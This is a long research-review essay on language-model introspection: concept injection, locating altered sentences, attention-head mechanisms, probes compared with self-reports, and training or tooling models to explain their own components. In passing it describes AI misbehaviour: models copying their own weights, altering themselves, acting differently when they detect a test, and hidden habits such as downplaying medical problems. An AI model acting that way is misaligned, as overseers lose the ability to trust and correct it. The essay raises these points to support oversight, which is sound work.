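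Concept injection seems well designed for the first condition, since the text is identical with or without an injection, and someone who had only the text could only guess whether there was one. But Singh and colleagues also present evidence that models confuse tampered activations with odd input. It is useful for a language model to notice when a word doesn't fit its context. If an injection triggers the same mechanism, the model may report that something is odd without being able to tell whether the oddity is in its activations or in the text.

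Two results count against the simplest version of this idea. Lindsey's models could copy a sentence correctly while reporting a concept that wasn't in it. And when Lederman and Mahowald put a stray "Bread" into the conversation without injecting anything, neither of their models claimed to detect an injected thought. But neither result shows that a model can tell injections from strange text in general. To test this, experimenters would have to mix injections with many kinds of strange text and ask the model which it had encountered.

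The second condition is harder to test, and Macar and colleagues' circuit doesn't settle whether it is met. The gates respond to how far the activations have moved from normal, so they detect something about the model's own state. But the simple rule that Singh and colleagues imagined, which only checks the size of the activations, would do that too.

### After a year of replications

In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviews the field and reruns many of its experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy". Other factors can account for much of the appearance of introspection, and Shiller concludes that these factors generally undermine the case for it. Many models also deny having mental states at all, so their answers partly reflect what they have learned to say about themselves.

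Shiller doesn't consider the question settled. The most promising candidates are models such as Claude, whose activations only their developers can examine. Similar behaviour in open models often has a less interesting explanation, so Shiller argues that researchers with access to the closed models now need to show that those models are different.

That seems fair for the yes-or-no results, especially in small models. Detection rates mean little unless researchers also report how often the model says "yes" to comparable questions. The evidence from inside Gemma is harder to dismiss, because resetting the gates removed most of the detections and copying them created false detections. There is a causal path from the disturbance to the report, even if "introspection" may be too strong a word for it. But Gemma is one model, and nobody has shown that Claude detects injections in the same way.

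### A thought that no component produced

Concept injection can test whether a model notices a state and what it can say about it, but not whether it knows which of its components produced the state. No component did, because the experimenter added the vector directly to the residual stream. If Opus 4.1 had replied that the thought about bread came from head 11 in layer 20, it would have been wrong, even if it had named the concept correctly.

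A model that reports an "injected" thought is in a sense right that the thought came from outside itself, but the experimenter has already told it that any unusual thought will have come from a researcher. When Lindsey left out this explanation and just asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 replies to injections suggested it had recognised the concept.

The mechanism in Gemma also provides no obvious way to identify a component. Evidence carriers respond to the direction in which activations have moved, so they would respond identically if an attention head added the same vector at the same place as the experimenter. Gemma also did not describe its gates and carriers when it reported an injection, and Macar and colleagues had to find them with transcoders.

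To test whether a model knows which component produced a state, an experimenter would need to keep the content fixed and vary the source. The experimenter could make one head produce the bread pattern in some trials and a different head produce it in others, then ask the model which head was responsible. The two patterns would have to be identical, or the model might learn to tell them apart by some incidental difference. The model could then identify the head only from some other trace, such as the layer or token at which the pattern appeared. Without such a trace, later layers would have no way to distinguish the two cases.

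## Can a model say where in its own processing a change occurred?

In concept injection, the model has no component to name, but the experimenter can still ask it where the change occurred. This comes closer than any yes-or-no question to asking a model about its own parts, and it avoids the push towards "yes" that distorts answers to yes-or-no questions.

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, a revised version of *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) measured that push in Llama-3.1-8B. When they made a strong injection in the first layer and counted any shift towards "YES" as a detection, accuracy was 97.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. But the same injection shifted the scores almost exactly as much when they asked questions like "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated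 at 0.999.

### Finding the altered sentence

Hahami and colleagues therefore showed the model ten short sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", and asked which one they had altered. They had added a concept vector to the activations at that sentence's tokens only. They wrote the start of the model's reply, up to the word "SENTENCE", and took the highest-scoring number from 1 to 10 as its answer, so a push towards "yes" couldn't raise its accuracy. They tested each set of sentences ten times, altering a different sentence each time, so a preference for one number or one sentence couldn't raise the average either.

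The model found the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, but it did well only when the injection was in an early layer. Its accuracy peaked at layer 2 (counting from 0), and from layer 11 onwards it did no better than guessing. When the researchers injected two sentences at different strengths, the model picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, again only in early layers.

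To see why the depth of an injection matters, Hahami and colleagues gave the model five sentences and altered one by injection at layer 2. In every trial, all 32 attention heads in the next layer shifted their attention most towards the altered sentence. The answer took longer to form, with the logit lens giving the right sentence 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. Meanwhile, the disturbance faded as later layers brought the residual stream back towards normal. A late injection therefore leaves the model too few layers to work out an answer. Hahami and colleagues think the model uses the same machinery for this as for ordinary text, rather than a special circuit for introspection.

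One dull explanation remains, which is that an altered sentence might attract the model's answer whatever the question is.

### Changes that carry no concept

According to *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026), that explanation fails for at least some kinds of change. The researchers tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion weights, using random damage instead of concepts. Dropout sets a random share of the activations to zero and scales up the rest. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each activation. In each trial, they damaged the activations for one of two sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. Once the damage was strong enough, all eight models were right at least about 80% of the time, and most were right every time.

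The researchers then damaged one of two sentences and asked an unrelated question, such as which sentence was about animals. A model that just favoured the damaged sentence would get about half of these questions wrong. But over a range of damage strengths, Qwen3-32B, for example, located the damage perfectly and still answered more than 95% of the topic questions correctly. The models also weren't just choosing the less probable sentence, since damaging the second sentence made its words *more* probable for most of them.

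Fornasiere and colleagues also asked models which kind of damage a sentence had received. Most models couldn't tell without examples. Two Qwen models could to some extent, although their published descriptions mention no training with either kind. Qwen3-32B did best when the researchers called the two kinds "masking" and "jitter". At the highest noise level, it correctly chose "jitter" 86.7% of the time. It showed no such pattern with 50 pairs of control labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", so the damage wasn't just pushing it towards one of the two options. The researchers don't know how a model connects the word "noise" with the effects of noise on its own activations. If the result holds up, a model can sometimes identify what kind of process disturbed it, which is a little closer to knowing a cause than identifying the disturbed sentence is.

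### Ten positions or none

In these location tests, the models had to pick a sentence. Zou and colleagues planted a concept at one of ten labelled words or word fragments in some runs and left other runs unaltered, and their models could also answer "none". They took the model's answer from its scores for the first token of the reply, so the model had no text of its own to examine for clues.

They repeated the test with digits, letters and number words as labels, both in order and shuffled. These are the averages over the six versions, with the worst result for unaltered runs in the last column:

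| Model | Right position when altered | Right answer ("none") when unaltered | Worst version for "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% | 73.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% | 13.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% | 50.0% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time, so all three models could locate many of the injections. Llama's results need some caution, though, because with shuffled digits it named a position for 26 of the 30 unaltered prompts and answered "none" for only 4. Its answer "6" would therefore be weak evidence that anything had happened at position 6, or at all.

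Zou and colleagues also tested the models on easy concepts. They tried nearly every English word in each model's vocabulary, kept the 300 that the model located best, and drew the test concepts from those. The surrounding words in the test were new, but the percentages don't show how well the models locate a typical concept.

The models hardly ever found the right position when the researchers swapped in an odd word without injecting anything, so they weren't just detecting a word that didn't belong. They also rarely located a random vector of the same size as the concept vector. Qwen located 0.8% of these, Llama 6.7% and Gemma none. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models respond to what researchers inject, not to just any large disturbance.

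### The heads behind the answer

In all three models, the residual stream at the end of the prompt shows whether the model will name a position before it shows which one. Zou and colleagues therefore looked for two groups of attention heads.

The researchers searched the middle layers for 32 heads that together affect whether the model reports a change, and called them gate heads. (Macar and colleagues used the term "gates" for different features in Gemma that have a similar role.) When the researchers replaced the gate heads' outputs in an unaltered run with those from an altered run, the model named a position more often. When they put the outputs from an unaltered run into an altered one, it answered "none" more often. Replacing the outputs of random sets of 32 heads from the same layers had less effect.

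Searches for the heads that switch reports on and the heads that switch them off each found a set of 32, but the two sets shared only 16 to 18 heads. So even if a model knew its heads perfectly, there would be no single list of the ones that made it report a change.

A few heads in a later layer affect which position the model names. Zou and colleagues called these router heads and found one in Llama and two in each of the other models. An injection makes a router head attend more to the token just after the altered one. When the researchers redirected this attention to a different position, the models named that position more often than any other answer, though the effect was weaker in Gemma.

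To separate the two roles, the researchers combined outputs from different runs. Suppose one run had an injection at position 3 and another had one at position 7. In a third run with no injection, they replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from the first run and the router heads' outputs with those from the second. The model should then answer 3 if the gate heads choose the position, or 7 if the router heads do.

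Over all such pairs, the models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. They named each of the other eight positions in 1% to 4% of trials and answered "none" in the rest. Llama named the gate heads' position no more often than an uninvolved one. So the gate heads affect whether the model reports a change but have little influence on which position it names.

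The researchers also reset the gate heads to their normal outputs during an altered run, while leaving the router heads' altered outputs in place. The models then answered "none" much more often than in an ordinary altered run. A model can therefore report that nothing happened even when the heads that normally guide its answer contain information about where the change occurred.

### How much does a correct location show?

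Finding the altered sentence may be easier than it seems. Rubin and colleagues had shown that a linear probe could find it when the model itself could not, and they repeated this comparison at several stages of training. They used a nine-sentence version of Hahami and colleagues' test on OLMo 3 32B, because its developers have published its weights from every stage. The vector they added was four times as long as a typical list of activations at that layer, about twice the relative strength at which Llama had scored 88%.

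With the injection at layer 0, the results were:

| Stage of training | Linear probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Guessing would give 11.1%. The comparison isn't quite fair to the model at this early stage of training, since the probe learned from labelled examples and the model had none. The model may not yet have been able to interpret the question, but that probably doesn't fully explain the delay. Fornasiere and colleagues found that, at earlier stages of training, a closely related OLMo model could answer simple questions about the two sentences well before it could find the damaged one.

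The probe got 37.2% right before training began. Rubin and colleagues also built three networks with random weights and removed the question and the instructions. A probe that read the activations just after the list of sentences still found the altered one 31.5% of the time at the highest strength. Accuracy fell to 21.5% when another 256 tokens of text came in between. Attention heads with random weights still mix information from earlier tokens into later ones, and that information includes some trace of the disturbance. When the researchers blocked all attention to the altered sentence in later layers, the trace disappeared.

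No one would call a random network introspective. Rubin and colleagues argue that since the architecture carries the location of a change forward by itself, the model only has to learn to read it. That doesn't require a general ability to inspect its own computation. They don't claim to have ruled out introspection.

The finished model's accuracy also depended on the injection layer, falling from 89.6% at layer 0 to 37.7% at layer 6, where the probe still reached 83.1%. A poor score at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a model can't locate changes in general.

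These results are hard to reconcile with Zou and colleagues' finding that models almost never located random vectors. Half of Rubin and colleagues' injections were random vectors. To reach 89.6% overall at layer 0, OLMo must have located at least 79% of them, even if it located every concept. The injection strengths were similar, so they don't explain the difference. The models were different, and Zou and colleagues altered one token instead of a whole sentence. But I suspect the most important difference is that their models could answer "none". A model that has to choose a number can use faint evidence about the location, but if it can answer "none", it may do so unless its gate heads respond. If so, Zou and colleagues' result shows that random vectors don't trigger a report, but not whether the models had any information about where the vectors were.

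### When the signal does not reach the answer

Ferrara found an even wider gap between probes and answers. In experiments on eight open models with up to 15 billion weights, Ferrara ran each prompt with and without a change to the model's activations, usually at layer 16, and asked the model whether its computation had changed. The largest set of trials had 11,216 usable pairs from two models. Given one altered and one unaltered run, a person relying on the models' answers would pick the altered one 50.07% of the time. The true figure is very unlikely to be above 50.15%.

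The same two models contained information about the change. Probes detected the change with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy at the layer where it occurred, and a few layers later they made no mistakes on the 48 held-out test examples. It was also possible to pass the test, since a model that Ferrara had trained for the task did so easily.

In a smaller set of trials, one of the two models, Qwen2.5-7B, always answered that nothing had changed. But Ferrara also asked how confident it was, and its confidence averaged 0.86 when nothing had changed and 0.62 when something had, so its confidence gave some indication of a change even though its answers didn't. Ferrara concludes that anyone overseeing a model should check its reports against its activations before relying on them.

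These models did much worse than the ones that Fornasiere and colleagues tested, most of which could also answer a yes-or-no question about a single damaged sentence. The depth of the changes may be part of the reason. Fornasiere and colleagues damaged every layer, starting with the first, while Ferrara altered nothing before layer 8. Hahami and colleagues' model was already failing to locate injections by about that depth. The experiments differ in other ways too, so this is only a guess.

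### A place in the text is not a component

In every successful location test, the correct answer was the label of a sentence or a token. When Llama correctly answers "6", it relies heavily on head 24 in layer 17, but the answer contains nothing about that head. The researchers had to find it by activation patching.

A transformer's design makes it much easier for the model to report where in the text a change occurred than which component it occurred in. A change at sentence 4 starts in the activations for that sentence, and each sentence has a label beside it in the prompt. To answer correctly, the model has to find the odd token and copy the label next to it, much as it would to answer "Which sentence mentions a dog?" The outputs of heads and neurons have no such labels.

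The layer where an injection is made strongly affects the model's answers, as the fall from 89.6% to 37.7% shows, so it must leave some difference in the activations. But the researchers asked the model to identify only the sentence, not the layer. In one version, Fornasiere and colleagues damaged only the first, middle or last third of the layers, and damage to the first third was slightly easier to locate than damage to all the layers. They could have used the same set-up to ask the model *which* third they had damaged. A model that answered correctly would have identified something about its own structure that doesn't appear in the text.

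### Asking about layers, heads and chips

Grace Kind (2025), in *Architectural Introspection, Hardware Introspection*, proposes names for two kinds of introspection. Architectural introspection is a model's ability to report facts about its own design, such as how many layers and attention heads it has or what numerical precision it uses, without having learned them from training or from the prompt. Hardware introspection is the ability to report on the machine that runs the model, such as what type of chip it is or whether heat has slowed the chip down. Kind thinks that some architectural introspection is possible in theory, but finds it hard to imagine how a language model could acquire hardware introspection.

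Asking these questions alone would prove little. The number of layers in Llama-3.1-8B is public, so a later model could have read it, and a correct answer would then fail Lindsey's grounding requirement. To avoid this, a researcher could change the fact and see whether the answer changes with it. For example, they could make the model skip two of its layers, or store its weights with 4 bits each instead of 16, and ask again.

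Reduced precision looks like the most promising change to test first. Rounding the weights disturbs the activations slightly, and some models can already recognise random noise in their activations. Fornasiere and colleagues list such rounding among the changes they would like to try next. Detecting heat looks hopeless by comparison, because a chip that slows down still does the same arithmetic, and the activations don't record how long a step took. Different types of chip can round numbers slightly differently, which could leave a trace, though far fainter than the damage in these experiments.

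A model that passed such tests would have some information about its construction, but it still might not be able to identify which part produced a thought. The fact that it has 32 layers would not help it find the layer that responded to "late March" in the holiday letter.

Ferrara asked about components more directly. In one set of experiments on three models, Ferrara changed the residual stream, a single attention head or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, at depths from layer 8 to layer 31. The models could not tell whether anything had changed, whichever part Ferrara altered. Ferrara also asked them to name the layer where the change occurred. Across 1,184 trials with a real change, the models said they couldn't in 967, gave no usable answer in 129 and gave a number in 88.

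Ferrara treats this as a refusal to answer, not as a chance-level score. Declining may well have been the most accurate reply. It may also have been a habit, since models learn from much text about what AI systems can't do. To find out, a researcher would have to make the model choose, as Hahami and colleagues did by writing the start of its reply.

### A fairer test of components

These studies suggest how to run the test outlined earlier, in which the model has to identify which of two attention heads was the source. A researcher could disturb one of the two heads in each trial, always at the same token. The disturbances should have equal effects on the model's output, because otherwise the model could distinguish the heads by the size of the effect. Ferrara found this difficult to arrange. Random disturbances meant to match the main one's effect came within about 1% of it in Qwen2.5-7B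 but exceeded it by about 40% in Mistral-7B.

The model would also need names for the heads. Fornasiere and colleagues gave models a few labelled examples of dropout and noise before testing them on a new sentence, and most improved. Labelled examples could also teach a model to call one head "A" and the other "B". Success would show that the model can use information about which head was responsible, although it might have learned only to tell two patterns apart, as a probe does. A harder test would leave out the examples and ask for the layer and head numbers, so the model would have to connect the pattern with the head's usual name.

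Researchers could test this in some models without disturbing their processing. Kind's list of architectural questions includes whether the model is a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. The software can record which experts processed a token, so a researcher could ask the model to name them and compare its answer with the record.

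In any of these tests, the researcher should first train a probe to identify the head or expert from the activations available to the model when it answers. If the probe succeeds and the model fails, the model has information that it can't report, as in Ferrara's experiments. If a good probe also fails, the information probably never reached those activations, so the model couldn't have reported it.

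## Can training or tools teach a model about its own components?

Ferrara's models couldn't report changes that a probe found easily, but a model Ferrara trained for the task reported them without trouble. So training can connect information inside a model to its answers, and it might do the same for information about the model's components. A developer could also skip the training and give the model a copy of its own weights, a recording of its activations and the tools that researchers use, so that it could study itself as a researcher would.

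### Training a model to detect injections

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models to report concept injections. They added each concept's vector only at the prompt's last token, about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In half of the training examples, the model had to name the injected concept. In another quarter, it had to do so even though the question suggested a different concept. The remaining examples contained either random noise or no injection. They tested the models on 121 concepts absent from training.

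Before training, no model detected more than 8.1% of the injections. After training, Qwen 2.5 32B detected 95.5% and named the right concept in 71.2% of trials. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 85.5%, while DeepSeek 7B, which is the same size, detected 50%. In the main test, no model reported an injection when there was none.

However, the trained Gemma 2 9B had learned to recognise a family of directions rather than to detect changes in general. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also calculated concept vectors by other methods and rescaled them to the same length. The model detected about nine in ten of the vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as those from its training, but fewer than one in ten of those that pointed elsewhere.

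The training also cut Gemma's score on school mathematics problems from 82.8% to 13%. With a slightly weakened version of the training, Gemma could still detect injections and scored 33.2%. Being able to detect injections did not help Gemma resist them. When a vector pushed it towards a wrong answer to a factual question, it gave that answer 39.6% of the time, compared with 14.1% before training. This may be partly because untrained models more often wrote nonsense under strong injections.

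Fonseca Rivera and Africa looked for the attention heads behind Gemma's new ability, but removing small groups of heads hardly affected it. Instead, the injected vectors turned layer by layer towards one shared direction. If someone asked this model which head produced its report of an injection, the right answer would be that no single head did.

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, trained three Llama models to find the altered sentence among ten. These are the average results for new concepts over all the layers and strengths they tried, where guessing would give 10%:

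| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% |

Even before training, the two larger models were right every time at their best combination of layer and strength. Training left that result unchanged but let them locate a wider range of injections.

Hahami and colleagues think the models learned a general way of reading changes in their own activations, because the smallest model also improved at identifying which of two injections was stronger, a task it was not trained on. Its average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, but guessing would give 50%, so the average is poor evidence of a general skill. The rise from 49.9% to 100% at the best setting is more convincing.

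The training worked much better when the software picked a random layer for each injection than when it always used the same one. Since the software had to keep track of that layer, Hahami and colleagues could have trained the models to name the layer instead of the sentence. This would have been a fairly easy way to try teaching the models about their own architecture.

Success after training is also weak evidence of what a model would report without it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a model that learned to name an injected pain state without error. Without that training, questions about the state produced almost no more reports of pain than matched control conditions did.

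### Training a model to explain its features

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) came closer to asking about components. They trained models to answer three kinds of question about a target model, using the results of interpretability experiments as the correct answers.

One kind of question was about features. If a direction in layer 12 is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The model doing the explaining received the direction itself as part of its input, in the place where a word would normally go. Li and colleagues took directions from a sparse autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B, trained several models to describe them, and tested the models on features they had not seen:

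| Model giving the explanation | Match with existing description | Prediction of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (its predecessor) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a better converter | 74.1 | 33.8 |

Both scores are out of 100. The second measures how well a description predicts where in a text a pattern is active, and it applies to whole lists of activations instead of single features. The "converter" translates the target's activations into a format the larger model can use.

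Another kind of question was about activation patching. Given "Paris is the capital of", the target answers "France". Li and colleagues replaced its activations at one token, across a quarter of its layers, with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explaining model had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. With Qwen3-8B as the target, a trained Qwen3-8B got the whole prediction right 64% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same facts about Qwen, was right 54.1% of the time, and Qwen without this training was right 5% of the time.

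For the last kind, Li and colleagues added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and asked how the target model's answer would change without it. Trained Qwen was right about itself 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% for untrained Qwen. Llama was right about Qwen 58.1% of the time.

In all these tests, only the explaining model changed, not the target. A trained Qwen was therefore describing itself as it was before the training, and Li and colleagues concede that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense. The difference could matter for components, because training might change which heads the model relies on.

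### Reading another model's activations

An explaining model doesn't have to be related to its target. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. In one demonstration, the target had learned to get the user to guess the word "tree" without saying it, as in the game Taboo. The oracle identified the word from the target's activations.

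It is hard to tell how an oracle gets such answers. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle can do well by reconstructing the text around an activation and answering from that text. An oracle that recovered the hints about branches and leaves could guess "tree" from them, as any player would.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues train an extra set of weights that makes a model report habits it picked up in training, such as downplaying medical problems. These reports could be very useful to an auditor, but a model's habits reveal even less about its components than its features do.

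### Which of these questions are about components?

Here is what each kind of training asks of a model:

| Training | What the model receives | What it must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fonseca Rivera and Africa | A prompt, often with an injection at one token | Which concept was injected, if any |
| Hahami and colleagues | Ten sentences, one of them altered | Which sentence |
| Li and colleagues, features | A direction and its layer | What kind of text activates it |
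| Li and colleagues, patching | A text, a token, a group of layers and new activations | How the answer would change |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Activations from a target model | Whatever the user asks about them |

Only the patching questions concern a physical part of the network, and that part is a quarter of all the layers. The model is also told the part and has to predict the effect, which is the reverse of tracing a thought to the part that produced it. A model that predicted patching results perfectly could still trace a thought by considering each group of layers in turn and picking the ones that would change its answer if patched. At 64% accuracy, a model would often pick the wrong groups.

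Researchers could use the same method for single attention heads, since patching can supply the right answers for those too. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, gives the sample question "In which layer is the location of Paris retrieved?" and proposes checking the model's answer by patching.

Belinda Li, the first author of the study with Qwen and Llama, calls this research programme introspective interpretability. Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, describes a future model that could tell an expert that neuron 19 in layer 5 had contributed to its answer and what that neuron usually represents. (The essay's printed date must be wrong, since it discusses papers from 2025.) *Understanding AI from the Inside* traces this ambition back to MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that worked from written rules and had a special system for explaining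 its decisions. For a neural network, someone has to work out the right explanations by experiment before a model can be trained to give them.

Li expects some kinds of introspection to appear without special training as models improve, but doubts this will include the ability to say where in the network something happens. Li also doubts most users would find neuron-level answers useful.

### Does a model have an advantage in explaining itself?

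The case for training a model to study itself, instead of training another model to study it, rests on the better performance of self-study in Li and colleagues' results. Singh and colleagues think self-study has this advantage because a model already works in its own internal format, while another model must first learn to translate it. On this view, the advantage follows from the architecture and is not evidence of introspection in the psychological sense.

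The feature results suggest that success depends on having activations similar to the target's, which a model can have without being the target. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the target model Llama-3.1-8B, described the target's features as well as the target did. The 70-billion-weight Llama improved a great deal once it had a better converter.

Li more or less accepts this explanation and doesn't regard it as an objection. The two sides disagree mostly about the word "introspection". If a shared format lets a model learn to explain itself from less data, that is a practical advantage either way. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% of its final score for matching the existing descriptions, while Qwen reached 35%. But a shared format would help a model find components only to a limited extent, because the residual stream still has no labels showing which head wrote what.

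The hint results are harder to explain by format, because the question is all text, with nothing to translate. A model could do well by partly working out its answer with and without the hint, as Binder and colleagues suggested for other predictions about behaviour. Singh and colleagues accept that such a simulation would use privileged access, though it wouldn't show how the model reaches its answer.

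Even this advantage may not be general. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a similar test with a wider range of prompts, in which models predicted whether an edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. Qwen3-8B and a chat version of Llama-3.1-8B each learned from data about itself and data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own.

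### How training can produce plausible answers

Suppose researchers train the model with the holiday letter to name the head behind each of its danger states, and head 11 in layer 20 is the right answer in 90% of the training examples. A model that always gives that answer will be right 90% of the time without using any information about its current state. In Li's simpler example, "Paris" obviously matters more than "the" in "Paris is the capital of", so a model can learn to name the important words without consulting anything inside itself.

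Such a model has what Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, call static self-knowledge. It has stored a fact about itself, which may be true. But training can't supply a fact for every situation, so the model's answers may fail in unfamiliar ones, where a developer would most need them.

A subtler failure occurs when the answer depends on the wrong internal signal. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), cited by Rubin and colleagues, found that accurate reports can rely on a signal that merely accompanies the one the model is supposed to report. For example, if heads 11 and 12 in layer 20 are nearly always active together, a model that has learned to answer "head 11" when it detects traces of head 12 will give highly accurate reports on ordinary text.

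An experimenter can test for this by silencing head 11 and leaving head 12 running. The two heads work in parallel, so silencing one doesn't affect the other. A model that still answers "head 11" has been using the wrong signal. Tang and colleagues found that including interventions in the training makes models rely less on such substitute signals. This makes sense, because when the two signals differ in the training examples, relying on the substitute starts to produce wrong answers.

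A good report should also stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. *Counterfactual Self-Reports Are Not Well-Posed* (2026) describes three open models that failed this test. Their reports switched from one mechanism to another when researchers kept an intervention fixed and changed only the examples in the prompt.

Some evidence suggests that training can produce more than imitation. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models on explanations of a similar model's behaviour. The trained models' explanations often fitted their own current behaviour better than that of the model they had been trained to explain. This happened only when the training explanations stayed close enough to the trained models' own behaviour.

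Guo and colleagues also used patching to compare what caused models' answers with what caused their explanations, using exam questions that came with hints. They copied activations between two prompts, one layer and token at a time. The changes that shifted a model's answer also shifted its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that in models that accurately described their simple preferences, the layers that held the preferences also seemed to produce the reports. The method could distinguish accurate from inaccurate models as groups, but not individually.

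These are good reasons to trust a report about a hint or a preference, but such a report is still not about components. The researchers located the shared layers by patching, and the models' explanations never mentioned those layers.

### A model that studies its own recordings

A model with tools would not need special training about itself, because it could run the same experiments as a researcher and read the results. AI agents already do interpretability work on other models. For example, some agents with access to a model's activations were better at working out what it had learned from narrow additional training than agents that could only question it. Li points out that such agents are limited by their tools and often only shift the search from a person to a program.

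*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes networks that altered their own processing and learned from the results. With experience, they got better at predicting the effects of such changes, including changes they had never tried. However, they failed to recover synergy, meaning effects that depend on parts acting together. This is a serious gap because parts of a model can compensate for each other, as GPT-2's backup heads do when other heads are disabled.

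Suppose an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B has completed "Paris is the capital of" with "France", and a user asks which attention head brought the answer to the last word. (A model this small would probably struggle with the investigation, but a larger one would follow the same steps.) The agent could proceed like this:

1. **Replay the answer.** The agent loads a copy of its weights, runs the recorded text through it and checks that the copy also answers "France".
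2. **Choose a comparison.** It runs "Rome is the capital of", which gives "Italy", and saves every head's output from both runs.
3. **Test the heads.** It copies one head's output at the last word from the Paris run into the Rome run, notes how much more likely "France" becomes, and repeats this for all 1,024 heads.
4. **Test the best candidates together.** It copies several high-scoring heads at once, then does the reverse, putting their outputs from the Rome run into the Paris run to see whether "France" disappears.
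5. **Try other cities.** It checks whether the same heads matter for Madrid and Cairo.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a standard score for the third step:

recovery = (*P*_patched − *P*_Rome) / (*P*_Paris − *P*_Rome)

Each *P* is the probability of "France". Say it is 0.80 in the Paris run and 0.01 in the Rome run, and that copying head 7 in layer 18 raises the second figure to 0.25. The score is then 0.24 / 0.79, or about 0.30, where 0 means that the head made no difference and 1 that it restored the answer completely. (These numbers are invented.)

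The agent could now report that head 7 in layer 18 restores about 30% of the difference between the Paris run and the Rome run. This report identifies a component and the comparison used to measure its effect, and anyone with the same weights can check it. None of the trained models in the studies above can produce such a report.

### Introspection or self-study?

The agent's report is accurate and grounded by Lindsey's criteria, since a different head would have led to a different report. But it fails the requirement that the path from state to report stay inside the model, because the path runs through saved files and a table of scores that any other reader could use.

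An agent that learns about its components by patching also fails Song and colleagues' stricter test, because another agent with the same files, tools and computing power would get the same numbers and reach the same conclusion. The agent has learned about itself the way the patient in their example learned of a fever from a thermometer, so "self-study" is a better name for this than "introspection".

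The agent might have a small advantage after it finds head 7. It could feed the head's output back into itself and describe what the output stands for, as Li and colleagues' models did with features. But a closely related model would probably do that just as well.

The result is still valuable, but a developer who wants to know which head to repair should prefer a patching score to a trained report, because the score comes from changing the head and observing the effect. Li and colleagues also say that in high-stakes cases, people must check a model's self-descriptions against more rigorous methods.

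### What self-study needs

A model would need permission to inspect its own weights, because chatbots normally have no access to the files that contain them. Developers have good reasons to withhold that access, since a model might copy its weights elsewhere if it could read them, or alter itself if it could change them. A tool that runs patching experiments on a frozen copy of the model and returns only the scores would be safer. Even then, Li and colleagues warn that understanding how it works might make a model better at deception, for instance by behaving differently when it detects a test.

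Self-study also takes a lot of computing. At 1,024 runs per token, testing every head for a 500-token answer would take 512,000 runs, not counting tests of combinations of heads. A shortcut called attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from how sensitive the output is to each activation. It needs far less computing, but the agent would still have to confirm the important results by actually patching the activations.

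Finally, the agent needs a record it can replay. Rerunning the saved text through the same weights should in principle reproduce the activations, but small differences can appear. When Rubin and colleagues reran some of their experiments, the activations did not always match the saved ones within the limits they had set, and the results depended on which software computed attention. The differences changed few of their probes' predictions, but they could matter for a borderline answer. Saving the activations avoids the problem, but takes about a quarter of a megabyte per token for Llama's residual stream alone. The developer must also keep the exact weights, which may be gone once a newer model replaces the old one.

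Even with all this, the agent can't know which heads are producing its answer while it is answering. When it writes "France", nothing in its activations needs to identify head 7 in layer 18. That information exists only after the experiments, and the agent gets it as text in a results file. While the agent reads the file and writes its report, other heads are producing the report, and the recording doesn't cover them.

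## Would more and faster self-checking loops help?

An agent that studies a recording of its own activations learns which attention head mattered only after it has answered. It might seem that the agent could remove this delay by checking itself more often or running more checks at once.

A self-checking loop is a process that reads some of a system's state, describes it and feeds the description back into the system. Putnam's machine has such a loop if the rest of the machine can act on the report that tube 312 has failed.

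### Speed, number and reach

Suppose the machine has 1,000 tubes and a single sensor, on tube 312. If the sensor takes a million readings a second instead of one, the machine will detect a failure in that tube sooner and may catch faults that were too brief to detect before. Ten sensors on the same tube would guard against a broken sensor. But neither change would give the machine any information about tube 313. That would require a sensor on tube 313, or on something that the tube affects in a recognisable way.

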